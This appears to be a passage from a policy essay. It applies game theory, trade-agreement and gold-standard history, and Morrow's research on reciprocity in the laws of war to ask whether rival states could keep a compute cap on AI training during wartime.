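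The threat to race forever is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Racing forever is also the harshest response in this simple game, so if the threat of it cannot deter A, a milder threat will not either.

The condition assumes that B discovers the cheating within a year. If B takes longer, A collects the gain from cheating several times before it loses anything. With the peacetime gain of 5, the limit holds if the delay is three years but fails if it is four. With these numbers, the wartime limit fails even if B notices promptly.

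That failure also weakens the limit in peacetime. If both states expect the agreement to collapse once they are at war, they will restrain themselves only until then. With a 5% chance of war each year, the future loss from cheating in peacetime falls from 18 to about 12, which still exceeds the gain of 5. Once the yearly chance of war passes about 21%, the peacetime cap fails too. A and B could therefore lose a peacetime cap that would otherwise work by adding a wartime cut that neither will keep.

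### Why the best agreement relaxes when temptation peaks

A cartel has the same problem when business is good. Its members agree to charge a high price, but each could take the others' customers by charging slightly less. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984; journal version 1986) analyzes what such firms would do as demand rises and falls. A boom raises the reward for undercutting because there are more sales to take. It does not raise the punishment, which is the loss of future profits, because those profits depend on average demand in later years.

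Suppose two firms would each lose 18 in future profits if their cartel broke down. In an ordinary year, the high price earns each of them 10. A firm that undercut would gain about 10 by taking its rival's share, which is less than the 18 it would lose, so neither does. In a boom, the high price would earn each firm 25, and a firm that undercut would gain another 25. The cartel's best response is to lower its price until each firm earns only 18. Neither firm can then gain more by undercutting than it would lose, so both stay in. If demand rises further, the price has to fall further.

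Rotemberg and Saloner also considered firms that can choose only between the full monopoly price and open competition. Such a cartel collapses in every big boom. Because these collapses leave fewer good years to lose, the punishment for cheating is weaker, and the cartel collapses in some smaller booms too. As evidence, they pointed to price wars among American railways in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, which came when demand was high, and to cement prices, which tended to fall in good times.

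Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger found the same pattern in a model of trade between two countries (*A Theory of Managed Trade*, 1988; journal version 1990). A country that buys a lot from abroad can gain by taxing imports, because foreign exporters cut their prices to keep selling. The gain is larger when it imports more. In the model, governments can keep trade free as long as the volume stays below a certain level. When trade surges above it, both raise their tariffs by the same amount. This reduces trade, and with it the gain from cheating, until neither wants to break the agreement. The higher tariffs keep the two governments cooperating, even though they look like a lapse into protectionism.

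For A and B, this reasoning favours a cap that relaxes in wartime. If the temptation to cheat rises in proportion to the limit's strictness, and the future loss from cheating stays at 18, the states can keep only 18/30, or 60%, of the full wartime strictness.

In terms of computation, suppose that without an agreement each state would train at 10^26 FLOP, and that every tenfold reduction below that level adds 10 to the temptation in wartime and 2.5 in peacetime. These assumptions reproduce the temptation of 30 for a wartime cap of 10^23 and of 5 for a peacetime cap of 10^24. Sixty per cent of three tenfold reductions is 1.8, so the strictest cap that A and B could keep in war is about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is looser than their peacetime cap. Even an unchanged cap of 10^24 would narrowly fail in war, with a temptation of 20. In peacetime, however, they could easily keep the 10^23 cap that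 they have set for war, because the temptation would be only 7.5.

Both economic models assume that each period's shock is independent of the last, so a boom today doesn't help predict demand tomorrow. But wars last for years, so a government in the first month of a war expects next year to resemble this one. As its temptation to cheat changes, the value it puts on future restraint may change too, which could alter the models' result.

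### A test on American tariffs

Governments do seem to relax their trade promises when the temptation to break them rises. Bown and Crowley (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements*, studied special tariffs that the United States imposed on goods from 49 trading partners between 1997 and 2006. World Trade Organization rules cap ordinary tariffs but let governments exceed the cap with antidumping tariffs on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices, and with safeguard tariffs against damaging surges of imports.

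In an average year, an industry in a given country had a 0.17% chance of facing a new antidumping tariff. Where imports had grown one standard deviation faster than usual the year before, the chance was 0.23%, or 35% higher. A similar difference in how far the United States could push down foreign prices at little cost to itself raised the chance by 88%. The chance was 76% lower in industries whose imports fluctuated more, where a surge was less unusual. The theory predicts all three results.

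Bown and Crowley repeated the analysis for the ten largest trading partners with a method that allows for related errors within the same industry or country. The effect of import growth remained clear, but the effect of power over prices became less certain, and chance could explain the effect of fluctuating imports.

The result on import growth matters most for A and B, but it could also be explained by industries lobbying harder for protection when they face import surges. Bown and Crowley's results held after they accounted for industry size, concentration and inventories. They could not observe whether trade cooperation would have broken down if the United States had kept its tariffs unchanged. A surge in steel imports is also a much smaller shock than a war, and the United States could tax one product while the rest of its trade continued. The study is decent evidence that governments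 loosen terms under pressure, but little evidence of how much they would have to loosen an AI cap to save it in a war.

### When a wartime limit could hold

So far we have assumed that the value of mutual restraint, b, is the same in war and peace. Supporters of limits that tighten in wartime argue that wartime haste makes racing more dangerous to both sides. If so, b is larger in war.

War also lowers the discount factor, d. A leader who is losing a war may not be in office next year, and the state may not survive. Suppose leaders with a peacetime discount factor of 0.9 think the war gives them a one in three chance each year of losing power. Their discount factor would then fall to 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, and d/(1 − d) would fall from 9 to 1.5.

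With b still at 2, the future loss is now only 3, so even the peacetime temptation of 5 would make A cheat. But if a wartime race endangers both sides so badly that b rises to 25, the future loss is 37.5. That exceeds the wartime temptation of 30, so the limit holds even though the leaders have become very impatient. The break-even value of b is 20, ten times its peacetime value.

This also requires the danger to last. If b drops back to 2 when the war ends, A will comply only if it expects at least three more years of fighting. If both sides expect the war to end by next summer, complying would prevent too little dangerous racing to be worthwhile for A.

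Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If A thinks b is 25 and B thinks it is 2, B's future loss is only 3 and B cheats. A can work this out, so it has no mutual restraint to protect and cheats too. Each government also has to know that the other believes in the danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, concludes that countries will keep having reasons to accelerate until they base coordination on common knowledge of the risks. The report's model assumes this knowledge by giving both countries the same information and the same view of the dangers.

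War makes common knowledge harder to establish. If B's scientists warned that A's next training run could get out of control, A's generals would suspect a trick to slow A down. Each government would also hide its failed tests, the best evidence of danger, because they would reveal what it was building.

Some evidence suggests that fear of AI was growing before the recent wars. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) cite warnings from researchers, opinion polls, a 2023 American executive order and the AI safety institutes that governments began setting up that year. They infer that states increasingly regard loss of control as harmful. Hegseth's instruction to treat slowness as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment suggests the opposite, and his view is a better guide than opinion polls to how the Pentagon would behave in a war.

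Even leaders who believe AI is dangerous may put off dealing with the danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contrasts a competing state's fear of immediate defeat by a more capable rival with its fear of future harm from misaligned AI. A leader who expects the country's capital to fall within a year has little reason to worry about a system that might escape control in three years.

The same paper measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. That multiple might be one for two enemies who care only about who is ahead. If they are equally capable and both slow down by the same amount, the difference between them is still zero, so mutual restraint gains them nothing unless racing is itself dangerous. For two states at war, b may therefore come almost entirely from reducing the shared danger, so a government that doubts the danger has almost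 no reason to comply.

Confidence can make a government discount the future as much as fear can. If A expects to conquer B or destroy all its data centres, it will also expect B to be unable to punish it for cheating. Both governments are most likely to keep the limits if they expect a long war that neither wins outright, and expect to have to deal with each other afterwards.

### Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

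All these calculations assume that a state gains by cheating while its rival holds back, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Some researchers think an AI race is instead a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race. The gain from cheating would then be negative, and the states would need reassurance more than punishment.

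*The Manhattan Trap* (Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because it is so dangerous. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) makes the related point that going fast is not clearly good for a country, even on selfish grounds.

The forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates when a state gains by building AI while the other side holds back. Let winning the race be worth W and losing it −W, let p be the chance of a catastrophe in which the winner loses control of its AI, and let −D be everyone's payoff in that case. If neither side builds, both get 0. A state that builds alone expects (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when p is above W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a chance of it above 10% turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The essay uses this result to answer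 the writer Hunter Ash, who had claimed that mutual restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. His claim holds only for someone who thinks catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

War could raise both the value of winning and the risk of racing. Suppose A and B put the risk at 15%, so that they are in a stag hunt in peacetime. If war triples the value of winning, the boundary rises from 10% to 25%, and they are back in a prisoner's dilemma although they fear AI as much as before. If hurried testing also doubles the risk to 30%, they return to a stag hunt. Whether a state would want to cheat in wartime thus depends on how much each rises.

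Even in a stag hunt, a state that is unsure of its rival may race. With the peacetime values, A should hold back only if it is at least 63% sure that B will too. In wartime, with the prize tripled and the risk doubled, A would have to be 78% sure, at a time when B had sent the inspectors home.

Roussel and colleagues put similar ideas into a more detailed model. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and a state that pauses avoids that risk. The table shows how bad a catastrophe would have to be, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely, for a state to pause. The figures follow from their formulas for rivals who are fairly certain what their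 technology can do.

| Situation | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, loser gets 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Evenly matched, loser gets nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Ahead (73% chance of winning), loser gets nothing | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Behind (27% chance of winning), loser gets nothing | 2.8 | 13.4 |

Two evenly matched states race if the harm from a catastrophe is below the lower figure in their row, and each pauses whatever the other does if it is above the higher one. Between the two figures they are in a stag hunt, in which each pauses only if the other does. If war leaves the loser with nothing, evenly matched states must fear catastrophe about twice as much before either will pause in response to the other's pause.

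The state that is behind is harder to restrain. At a cost of 2, the leader would pause if its rival did, but the rival would race to catch up, so the leader races as well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. Players chose safe or unsafe development in each round, and two players who both chose unsafe development scored twice as much per round as two who both chose safety. Mutual safety scored higher over the whole race only because risk built up, and only if that risk could exceed about 13%. A player who considered only the current round would never have chosen safety. The experiment was an abstract game, so it is weak evidence about governments, but a government that is losing a war is both behind and short of time.

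Repeated play may not help either if a breakthrough could end the game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China each end up sabotaging the other. Adding repeated play, "wonder weapons" or the chance of a preemptive strike makes the competition worse. In the model, only cumulative dangers to both countries could make cooperation possible.

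The stag hunt reasonably describes a race to superintelligence between governments that fear it, but it fits A and B's wartime cut poorly because the cut bans runs that both accept in peacetime. Unless they come to think war makes those runs much more dangerous, each will want to cheat even if it is sure the other is complying. They will then comply only if cheating would bring a large future loss or if something lowers the temptation.

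### Suspending the limit and restoring it afterwards

Finn Kydland, one of the two economists who described the flood plain problem, later studied a promise that governments suspended in war. Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price. In a major war, it would be tempted to print more money than its gold could back. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argue that the leading countries dealt with this by building an exception into the promise. A government could stop paying out gold during a war, as long as it returned to the old price after the war and a period of adjustment. People who expected it to return to that price would keep lending to it during the war.

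Britain twice suspended gold payments in wartime and later restored them. The Bank of England stopped paying out gold in February 1797, after a run on the country's banks and under threat of a French invasion. People expected the suspension to last for months, but the Bank did not fully return to gold until 1821. Britain left gold again because of the First World War and returned at the prewar gold price in 1925, after a painful fall in prices. The United States issued paper money (greenbacks) during its Civil War and restored payment in gold in 1879, under a law that Congress had passed by a majority of one.

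The delays show how tempting it is to put off restoring a limit. After the war with France ended in 1815, the Bank repeatedly asked for more time. Bordo and Kydland count those postponements as departures from the rule because the emergency was over. An earlier version of their paper (1990) also notes that other countries often treated the gold standard more as a desirable goal. Even so, investors seem to have believed in the American promise. Prices of bonds payable in gold and in paper implied that from 1869 investors expected greenbacks to recover, and in most periods their forecasts were close to what happened.

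A and B could copy this design by suspending their cap when war breaks out and restoring it within a year of peace. Instead of resisting a temptation of 30 during the war, they would have to return to the cap afterwards, when the temptation is 5 and the future loss is 18. Newby (2009), in *The Suspension of the Gold Standard as Sustainable Monetary Policy*, similarly models the gold standard as a commitment that works only in peacetime. The government in her model keeps its plan to restore gold because the public would retaliate if it did not.

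A wartime exemption is also harder to abuse than most escape clauses, because outsiders can see a major war. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, argue that escape clauses are abused because only the government itself knows how much political pressure it is under.

One objection is that suspending the cap leaves AI unrestrained when governments are most reckless. A government can withdraw paper money, at some economic cost, but it cannot make its engineers forget what they learned during a war. If an AI system had escaped human control in the meantime, it would be too late to restore the cap. Delay also does more harm with AI. At the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms cited earlier, the same amount of computation would become about 700 times as productive in six years, the time Britain took after 1815.

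The punishment for breaking the promise also differs. Bordo and Kydland see the gold standard mainly as a promise governments made at home, and a government that broke it would have found it harder to borrow for its next war. A's promise is to B, and after a war B may be too weak to punish A by racing, or may have a government that A installed.

A and B could loosen the cap in wartime instead of suspending it. With the earlier numbers, a wartime cap of 10^25 FLOP would create a temptation of 10, which the future loss of 18 outweighs. Both states could then train models with ten times as much computation as in peacetime, still a tenth of what they would use without an agreement. Someone who mainly wants to preserve cooperation would accept this, but not someone who thinks a hurried wartime run at 10^25 FLOP could be catastrophic. If both governments shared that fear, b would be larger and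 they might be able to keep a stricter cap.

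## How reciprocity enforces the laws of war

States have kept some promises to each other while at war. The laws of war, most of them in the Hague and Geneva Conventions, restrict how armies fight, for example by banning poison gas and protecting prisoners. Most of these rules require little of a state until fighting begins, so they are the closest working precedent for A and B's wartime cut. Both have to work without an outside enforcer.

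The enemy can still practise reciprocity, answering restraint with restraint and violation with violation. James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, built a theory of how this works and tested it on nearly a century of wars. He presented draft chapters at the IILJ, a New York University law institute, in its *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), and published the finished book, *Order within Anarchy*, in 2014.

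### How a peacetime promise can survive a war

Morrow treats a war as a series of battles. Each win brings a side closer to victory, and either side can surrender before the next battle to avoid further losses. Breaking the rules during a battle makes a side more likely to win and increases the enemy's losses, but the violator suffers too, for example by losing bombers over enemy cities.

Morrow (2009), in *Modeling Minutia*, works out when a side would break the rules if it could ignore the enemy's response. Let r be the increase in its chance of winning the battle, S how much better off it would be after winning that battle than after losing it, and c the extra cost to itself. It breaks the rules if

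r × S > c

Suppose a violation raises a side's chance of winning a battle by 10 percentage points but also does that side 3 units of harm. Early in a long war, one battle changes little. If winning it rather than losing it is worth 20 units, the violation gains the side only 2, so it complies. When the enemy is close to surrender, one more win could end the war. Winning might then be worth 60 units, and the violation would gain the side 6, which is more than the harm.

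If neither side would gain from violations, both comply without a treaty. If only one would gain, a treaty will probably fail, because the other side would hurt itself by retaliating in kind. A treaty helps when both sides would gain from their own violations but lose more from the enemy's. In this prisoner's dilemma, both can do better by agreeing before the war not to use certain strategies. If one side breaks the agreement, the other stops complying in the next battle.

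Enemies could draw the line between allowed and forbidden strategies in many places, so each has to know where the other expects it to be. Morrow calls this shared expectation a common conjecture, a term from game theory. A treaty puts it in writing. By ratifying (formally accepting) the treaty, a state announces that it intends to comply if its enemy does. Refusing to ratify can be just as informative. Japan, for example, did not ratify the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, and its army went on to abuse prisoners during the Second World War.

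The agreement is weakest when one side is about to win, because the temptation to violate it is then greatest and a defeated enemy cannot retaliate. But a state that would gain from violating it on the first day has no reason to wait. The model therefore predicts that most first violations come early in a war, and that any late ones come from the winning side.

### What warring states did between 1899 and 1991

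Morrow and his main research assistant, Hyeran Jo, covered wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the 1991 Gulf War. They split each war into pairs of enemies and examined how each side treated the other on nine issues: aerial bombing, armistices, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners, the wounded and declarations of war. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and Germany's treatment of French prisoners count as separate cases.

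They rated how serious and how frequent the violations were, and Morrow combined these ratings into four levels. Full compliance means the sources reported no violations. High compliance allows minor violations and occasional serious ones. Under low compliance, serious violations are common, and under noncompliance they are so common that the rule no longer matters. Morrow left declarations of war out of the main analysis because a state can break that rule only at the start of a war. Of the 947 remaining cases with some evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% noncompliance.

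Enemies tended to behave alike. Morrow compared 533 pairings, each covering two enemies on one issue. Both sides had the same level of compliance in 54% of them and were no more than one level apart in 93%. If each side had ignored the other, those figures would have been about 33% and 78%. Retaliation doesn't explain all of the similarity, because few states use gas and nearly all harm civilians, whatever their enemy does.

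To separate these influences, Morrow used ordered probit, a statistical method that estimates the chance of each level of compliance while holding the issue, the balance of power and other factors constant. Each side's conduct also affects the other's, which would make retaliation look stronger than it is, so he replaced the enemy's actual conduct with a prediction based on other factors. He still found reciprocity after this correction. Where both sides had ratified the treaty, a state's compliance fell by about one level when its enemy went from full compliance to noncompliance.

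The 2009 draft reports that responses to violations were 28 to 162% stronger when both sides had ratified. That range combines two different comparisons, which a note in the draft gives separately, with a lowest figure of 26% rather than 28%.

| Responding state | Stronger than if neither side had ratified | Stronger than if only the responding state had ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 26% | 162% |
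| Other government | 43% | 117% |

The largest figures mostly reflect how weakly states retaliated when they alone had ratified. Ratification by both sides made the response moderately stronger than ratification by neither, but that advantage disappears in the simple averages. The two sides' levels of compliance differed by 0.50 on average whether both or neither had ratified, and by 0.66 where only one had. If AI agreements followed the same pattern, a wartime cut that only A ratified could work worse than no cut.

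Democracies that had ratified a treaty showed more restraint, while other governments' ratification made little difference unless the enemy had ratified too. The peer-reviewed version, Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, reports the same contrast. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of all, but about a third of their extra violations came from aerial bombing, for which there was no treaty to ratify.

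On this evidence, China would learn something about American intentions if the United States ratified an AI treaty, but the United States would learn very little from China's ratification alone. Ratification by both could still strengthen each side's retaliation. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting would not have this effect, because neither government has ratified a treaty on it.

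Violations tended to come early. In Morrow's estimates, the daily risk of a first violation fell by more than a third within ten days of a war's start and to an eighth of its initial level within a year. Once one side had broken a rule, the other had almost a five-in-six chance of breaking it within five days and a 95% chance within a month. This timing cannot show that the second side was retaliating, because it might have broken the rule anyway.

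Morrow's prediction about winners did less well. He found nine cases in which serious violations began after at least a year of war. The violator was clearly winning in none and clearly losing in one, and in five the fighting favoured neither side. These cases give little support to his prediction or to the common belief that desperate losers break the rules.

He also examined 17 cases in which a state committed serious violations unexpectedly early. In 11, he judged, the violator stood to gain even if its victim retaliated. The threat of retaliation in kind was weak when France interned 45,000 enemy civilians at the start of the First World War, because far fewer French citizens were living in Germany and Austria-Hungary. It was also weak when Italy bombed Ethiopian civilians in 1935, because Ethiopia had too few aircraft to respond.

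States also seem to have retaliated mainly on the same issue as the original violation. Morrow checked whether unusually bad conduct by one side on one issue went with unusually bad conduct by its enemy on another. Of 28 possible links between issues, five passed a loose statistical test, and about three would have passed by chance. In two of the five, worse conduct by one side went with better conduct by its enemy. Armies may still have used gas in response to abuse of prisoners in particular wars, but Morrow found no general pattern of retaliation across issues.

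### Violations that no government ordered

A government may want to keep the rules but fail to make its soldiers keep them. The enemy then sees violations without knowing who decided on them. Morrow calls any difficulty in judging what the other side is doing "noise", and he thinks it explains why some rules hold better than others.

The table shows how often at least one side broke the rules. It also shows the sum of the two sides' compliance levels, which ranges from 2 (both sides complied fully) to 8 (the worst possible).

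| Issue | Who could usually break the rule | Pairings with any violation | Average combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Those who control the weapons | 23% | 2.5 |
| Armistices | Local commanders | 62% | 3.3 |
| Aerial bombing | Pilots | 75% | 3.4 |
| Conduct at sea | Ship captains | 76% | 3.6 |
| Cultural property | Any soldier | 97% | 4.2 |
| The wounded | Any soldier | 97% | 4.2 |
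| Prisoners | Any soldier | 93% | 4.6 |
| Civilians | Any soldier | 98% | 5.1 |

When Morrow held other influences constant, bombing and conduct at sea swapped places, but the order was otherwise unchanged. Some of the contrast comes from how he filled gaps in the records. When he had evidence about only one side, he usually assumed that the other had committed a few violations against civilians, prisoners, the wounded and cultural property, but none at sea or with gas. Those assumptions favour his theory, but he reports that the main patterns remained when he dropped the cases that depended on them.

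The record on gas may also be good simply because armies had little reason to use it. The draft describes the battlefield advantage of chemical weapons as sometimes "fleeting". The table doesn't show how much of the good record is due to central control and how much to this weak incentive.

Where any soldier can break the rules, restraint can collapse without either government deciding to abandon it. Some Japanese soldiers in the Second World War raised white flags to lure Americans into the open and kill them. American troops responded by ignoring white flags and taking no more prisoners. After repeated attacks, American medics facing the Germans armed themselves, which violated their own protected status. A government that retaliates for an accidental violation may start a cycle of reprisals neither side wanted, but if it ignores a deliberate violation, it invites more.

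Expectations about the enemy alone can determine how many soldiers break the rules. In one part of the model, soldiers meet opponents at random and each chooses whether to comply. Suppose a fifth would break the rules even if they were sure the enemy would comply, and a soldier loses 1.1 if only his opponent breaks them and 1 if both do. Under the equations in Morrow's mathematical chapter, the share of soldiers who break the rules could settle at either 23% or 100%, even though the soldiers and their temptations are the same in both cases. At 100%, each soldier breaks the rules to protect himself because he expects his opponent to break them.

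Governments can limit violations by monitoring their own troops and punishing offenders. In the model, a government monitors enough to deter every violation if detection takes few enough resources, and otherwise doesn't monitor at all. Real armies fall somewhere in between, but the result helps explain why a government might sincerely support a rule and still tolerate soldiers who break it.

Precise rules should reduce noise by making deliberate violations easier to recognise, but the draft's evidence for this is inconsistent. According to one passage, once both sides had ratified, they responded no more strongly to clear violations than to disputed ones. According to another, clear violations drew stronger responses. A and B's cap would be precise because it is a number, but this evidence does not establish that precision would make retaliation more reliable.

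### Whether the treaties changed anyone's conduct

*Covenants without the Sword* (2006), by Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco, analysed wars between states from 1900 to 2003. It found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians than other states. This was true even of democracies and of wars in which both sides had signed. States killed more civilians when doing so served their aims, for example when they were fighting a war of attrition, fighting guerrillas or trying to annex territory.

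The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Valentino and his co-authors looked only at the killing of civilians, where Morrow found the worst compliance and where victims are least able to retaliate. Treaties might restrain the use of gas or the abuse of prisoners even if they don't protect civilians.

On the four issues where any soldier can break the rules, Morrow's data do show better conduct when both sides had ratified, with an average combined score of 4.4, compared with 5.1 when neither had. But those issues include the treatment of civilians, who had no full convention of their own until 1949. Many of the unratified cases may therefore concern civilians, so much of the difference could be due to the issue rather than ratification. The null result is a serious warning for A and B, because training a bigger model in wartime would also serve a military purpose.

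Von Stein's doubt about monetary rules applies here too, because the governments that ratified may have been the ones that already intended to show restraint. Morrow partly accepts this point, since he treats ratification as a way for governments to reveal their intentions. Learning B's intentions this way would help A decide whether to trust B, even if ratifying did not change them. But Wallace found that states with worse records ratified the Geneva Conventions sooner, which suggests that ratification is often an unreliable signal.

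Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War shows how hard it is to tell whether reciprocity causes restraint. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's 2014 book, reports that about 4% of Western prisoners died in German camps, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had not, which fits Morrow's theory. However, the Nazi leadership also regarded Slavs as inferior and planned to take their land, so Germany would probably have let Soviet prisoners die even if the Soviet Union had ratified.

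Morrow also could not trace most wars violation by violation, so each compliance score is a judgement about the whole period of fighting. Two enemies might both score badly because the war was brutal from the start, without either copying the other. Morrow accounted for how deadly each war was, and found that deadlier wars had worse records, but battle deaths are a rough measure of brutality. Chilton adds that Morrow's tests are hard to follow even for readers trained in statistics, which makes it harder to judge how reliable the results are.

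Chilton also doubts that ratification will keep its value as a signal. By the time he wrote, 196 countries had joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, so membership no longer distinguished one government from another. A new AI treaty would provide new information at first, but a signature from 2027 would be weak evidence about a different government in 2040. He concludes that, if Morrow is right, pressuring states to ratify would be a mistake, since a reluctant signature reveals less. If A offered B trade concessions in return for accepting the wartime cut, B's acceptance would also reveal less.

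Many lawyers object to basing the laws of war on reciprocity. The 1949 Geneva Conventions require states to respect their rules "in all circumstances" and forbid reprisals against the people they protect. If one state starves its prisoners, its enemy must still feed the prisoners it holds, because those prisoners did not commit the crime. Bryan Peeler, a political scientist, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025) that reformers wanted to stop governments from excusing cruelty by saying the other side started it.

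This is mainly a claim about what states should do, so it can be true even if most states retaliate. Peeler himself thinks reciprocity persists in practice. He notes that Britain and the United States objected to giving irregular fighters prisoner-of-war protections without a guarantee that those fighters would protect their own prisoners in the same way. He also uses the political scientist Robert Keohane's distinction between specific reciprocity, an immediate exchange between two parties, and diffuse reciprocity, a broader expectation that good conduct will bring rewards over time. A state that expects respect or help from other countries in return might keep sparing prisoners after its enemy has stopped.

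Morrow's data suggest that states rarely hold back when they are able to retaliate. He listed the cases in which one side behaved well while the other committed frequent serious violations. In most of them, the restrained side had little ability to retaliate. He counted only seven in which it seemed to have chosen not to retaliate, and nearly all of those involved the wounded.

### What carries over to AI

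Like the ban on gas, a cap on large training runs is a rule that an ordinary soldier cannot break on his own. He would need somebody to issue him the gas, or a cluster of advanced chips to start the run. The people who could break the cap without orders are mostly the heads of AI companies, whom a wartime government could watch fairly easily. If a state discovered such a run at a rival's declared data centre, it could reasonably assume that the rival's government had ordered or tolerated it.

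Limits on military use of AI look more like the rules on prisoners. If the enemy jams the radio link, one of A's drone crews might let a weapon choose its own target without asking a general. B could not easily tell whether the crew had made that decision itself or was following national policy. If B's crews expected A's drones to attack without human control, they would have a reason to let their own do the same. Morrow's findings suggest that such a rule would often break down, even if both governments wanted to keep it.

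But the comparison with gas also makes the training cap look stronger than it is. Morrow's good scores are for the use of gas, which troops under attack usually notice at once. Secretly making and storing gas is closer to training a forbidden model, and his scores do not cover that. A training run has no immediate victims to report it, so B would have to rely on inspectors, intelligence or other monitoring.

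Secret research would be even harder to detect. A small team could look for better algorithms on an unmonitored cluster. At the rate cited earlier, a year of secret progress would help A as much as tripling its cap. B could not retaliate against research it did not know about. If B suspected such research but had no proof, it might start cheating as a precaution, much as soldiers do when they expect the enemy to break the rules.

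Compliance would be especially hard to judge in the first days of a war. If A had a large training run under way, B might see the chips still running on the third day and not know whether A was cheating or was slow to shut down. When the laws of war were broken, the second violation usually followed the first within five days. A and B could avoid some false alarms by allowing a fixed number of days to shut down runs, but each would then get a few more days of training just when it most wanted them.

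Even if A clearly violated the cap, B would face an awkward choice. Retaliating in kind means training above the cap, which is the race the agreement was supposed to prevent. B could punish A some other way, but it would already be fighting A with most of the means it was willing to use. B's threat to race can still deter A, but only under the condition in the previous section.

B's threat to retaliate becomes less believable if B fears the technology itself. A government that thought a large run might escape human control would hesitate to answer one dangerous run with another, and A could exploit that hesitation. The governments with the strongest reason to want the cap might therefore be the least able to enforce it by reciprocity. Retaliation could also endanger neutral countries, which would have broken no promise. Lawyers object to reprisals for a similar reason, and the objection would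 be stronger here because an uncontrolled AI system could harm far more people than a reprisal against prisoners.

Retaliation also deters A only if A would be worse off if the agreement collapsed. *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy* points out that a state may break a rule that puts it at a disadvantage even if its enemy then breaks the rule too. Suppose A has ten times as many chips as B. Under the wartime cut, both train at 10^23 FLOP. If the agreement collapsed, A could train at 10^27 and B at 10^26, so A would regain the advantage the cut took away. Unless A feared the dangers of racing, it would have reason to break the cut on the first day, as France broke the rules on enemy civilians in 1914.

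Reciprocity also fails if a breakthrough lets A disable B's networks and data centres before B can respond. A would then be in the same position as an army one battle away from victory. Some 2025 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP, so a single secret run at that level would be unlikely to decide a war. A decisive lead would probably require a much larger run or a breakthrough in algorithms. B's monitors would have a reasonable chance of noticing a run that large, but they could easily miss an algorithmic breakthrough.

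## How earlier limits held up under war and rivalry

A closer look at four older limits can help explain why states kept one rule and dropped another, which Morrow's averages across dozens of wars can't do. The four are the bans on poison gas, the 1936 rules on submarines, the pledges not to bomb cities and the 1972 ban on biological weapons. They differed in how much a state could gain by breaking them, whether the victim would notice and whether the victim could reply in kind.

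### Poison gas

In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, before anyone had developed one. Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence*, a study of why states have withheld chemical and nuclear weapons, reports that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter. The ban applied only in wars between its members and lapsed if a non-member joined the fighting.

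By the spring of 1915 the Western Front had been stuck for months, and a weapon that could clear a trench looked valuable. On 22 April, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released chlorine from thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry it to the French lines. Because the gas came from cylinders, Germany could claim that it had kept to the wording of the ban, which covered shells. It also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery.

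The victims of Germany's first chlorine attack knew at once what had happened, and Britain replied with chlorine five months later. The prospect of retaliation had not stopped Germany, which had by far the strongest chemical industry in Europe and could hope to come out ahead even if both sides used gas. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers by the end of the war but did not decide the outcome.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but let states make and store it, and many members reserved the right to use it against anyone who used it first. The protocol grew out of a conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922. A committee of experts there unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon, but Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, pushed through a complete ban. Price and Tannenwald argue that other governments agreed because the ban seemed to repeat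 the promise of 1899 and left them free to prepare for gas warfare. This complicates Downs and his co-authors' suspicion of undemanding treaties, because a promise that required almost nothing in 1899 made a more serious one possible a generation later.

In the Second World War, Britain and Germany built up large stocks of gas and warned that they would retaliate, but neither used it in battle against the other. The Nazi regime did murder people with gas in its death camps, where the victims could not retaliate. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with gas, and they advised against it. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies knew nothing about, but Hitler's advisers told him, wrongly, that the Allies probably had them too.

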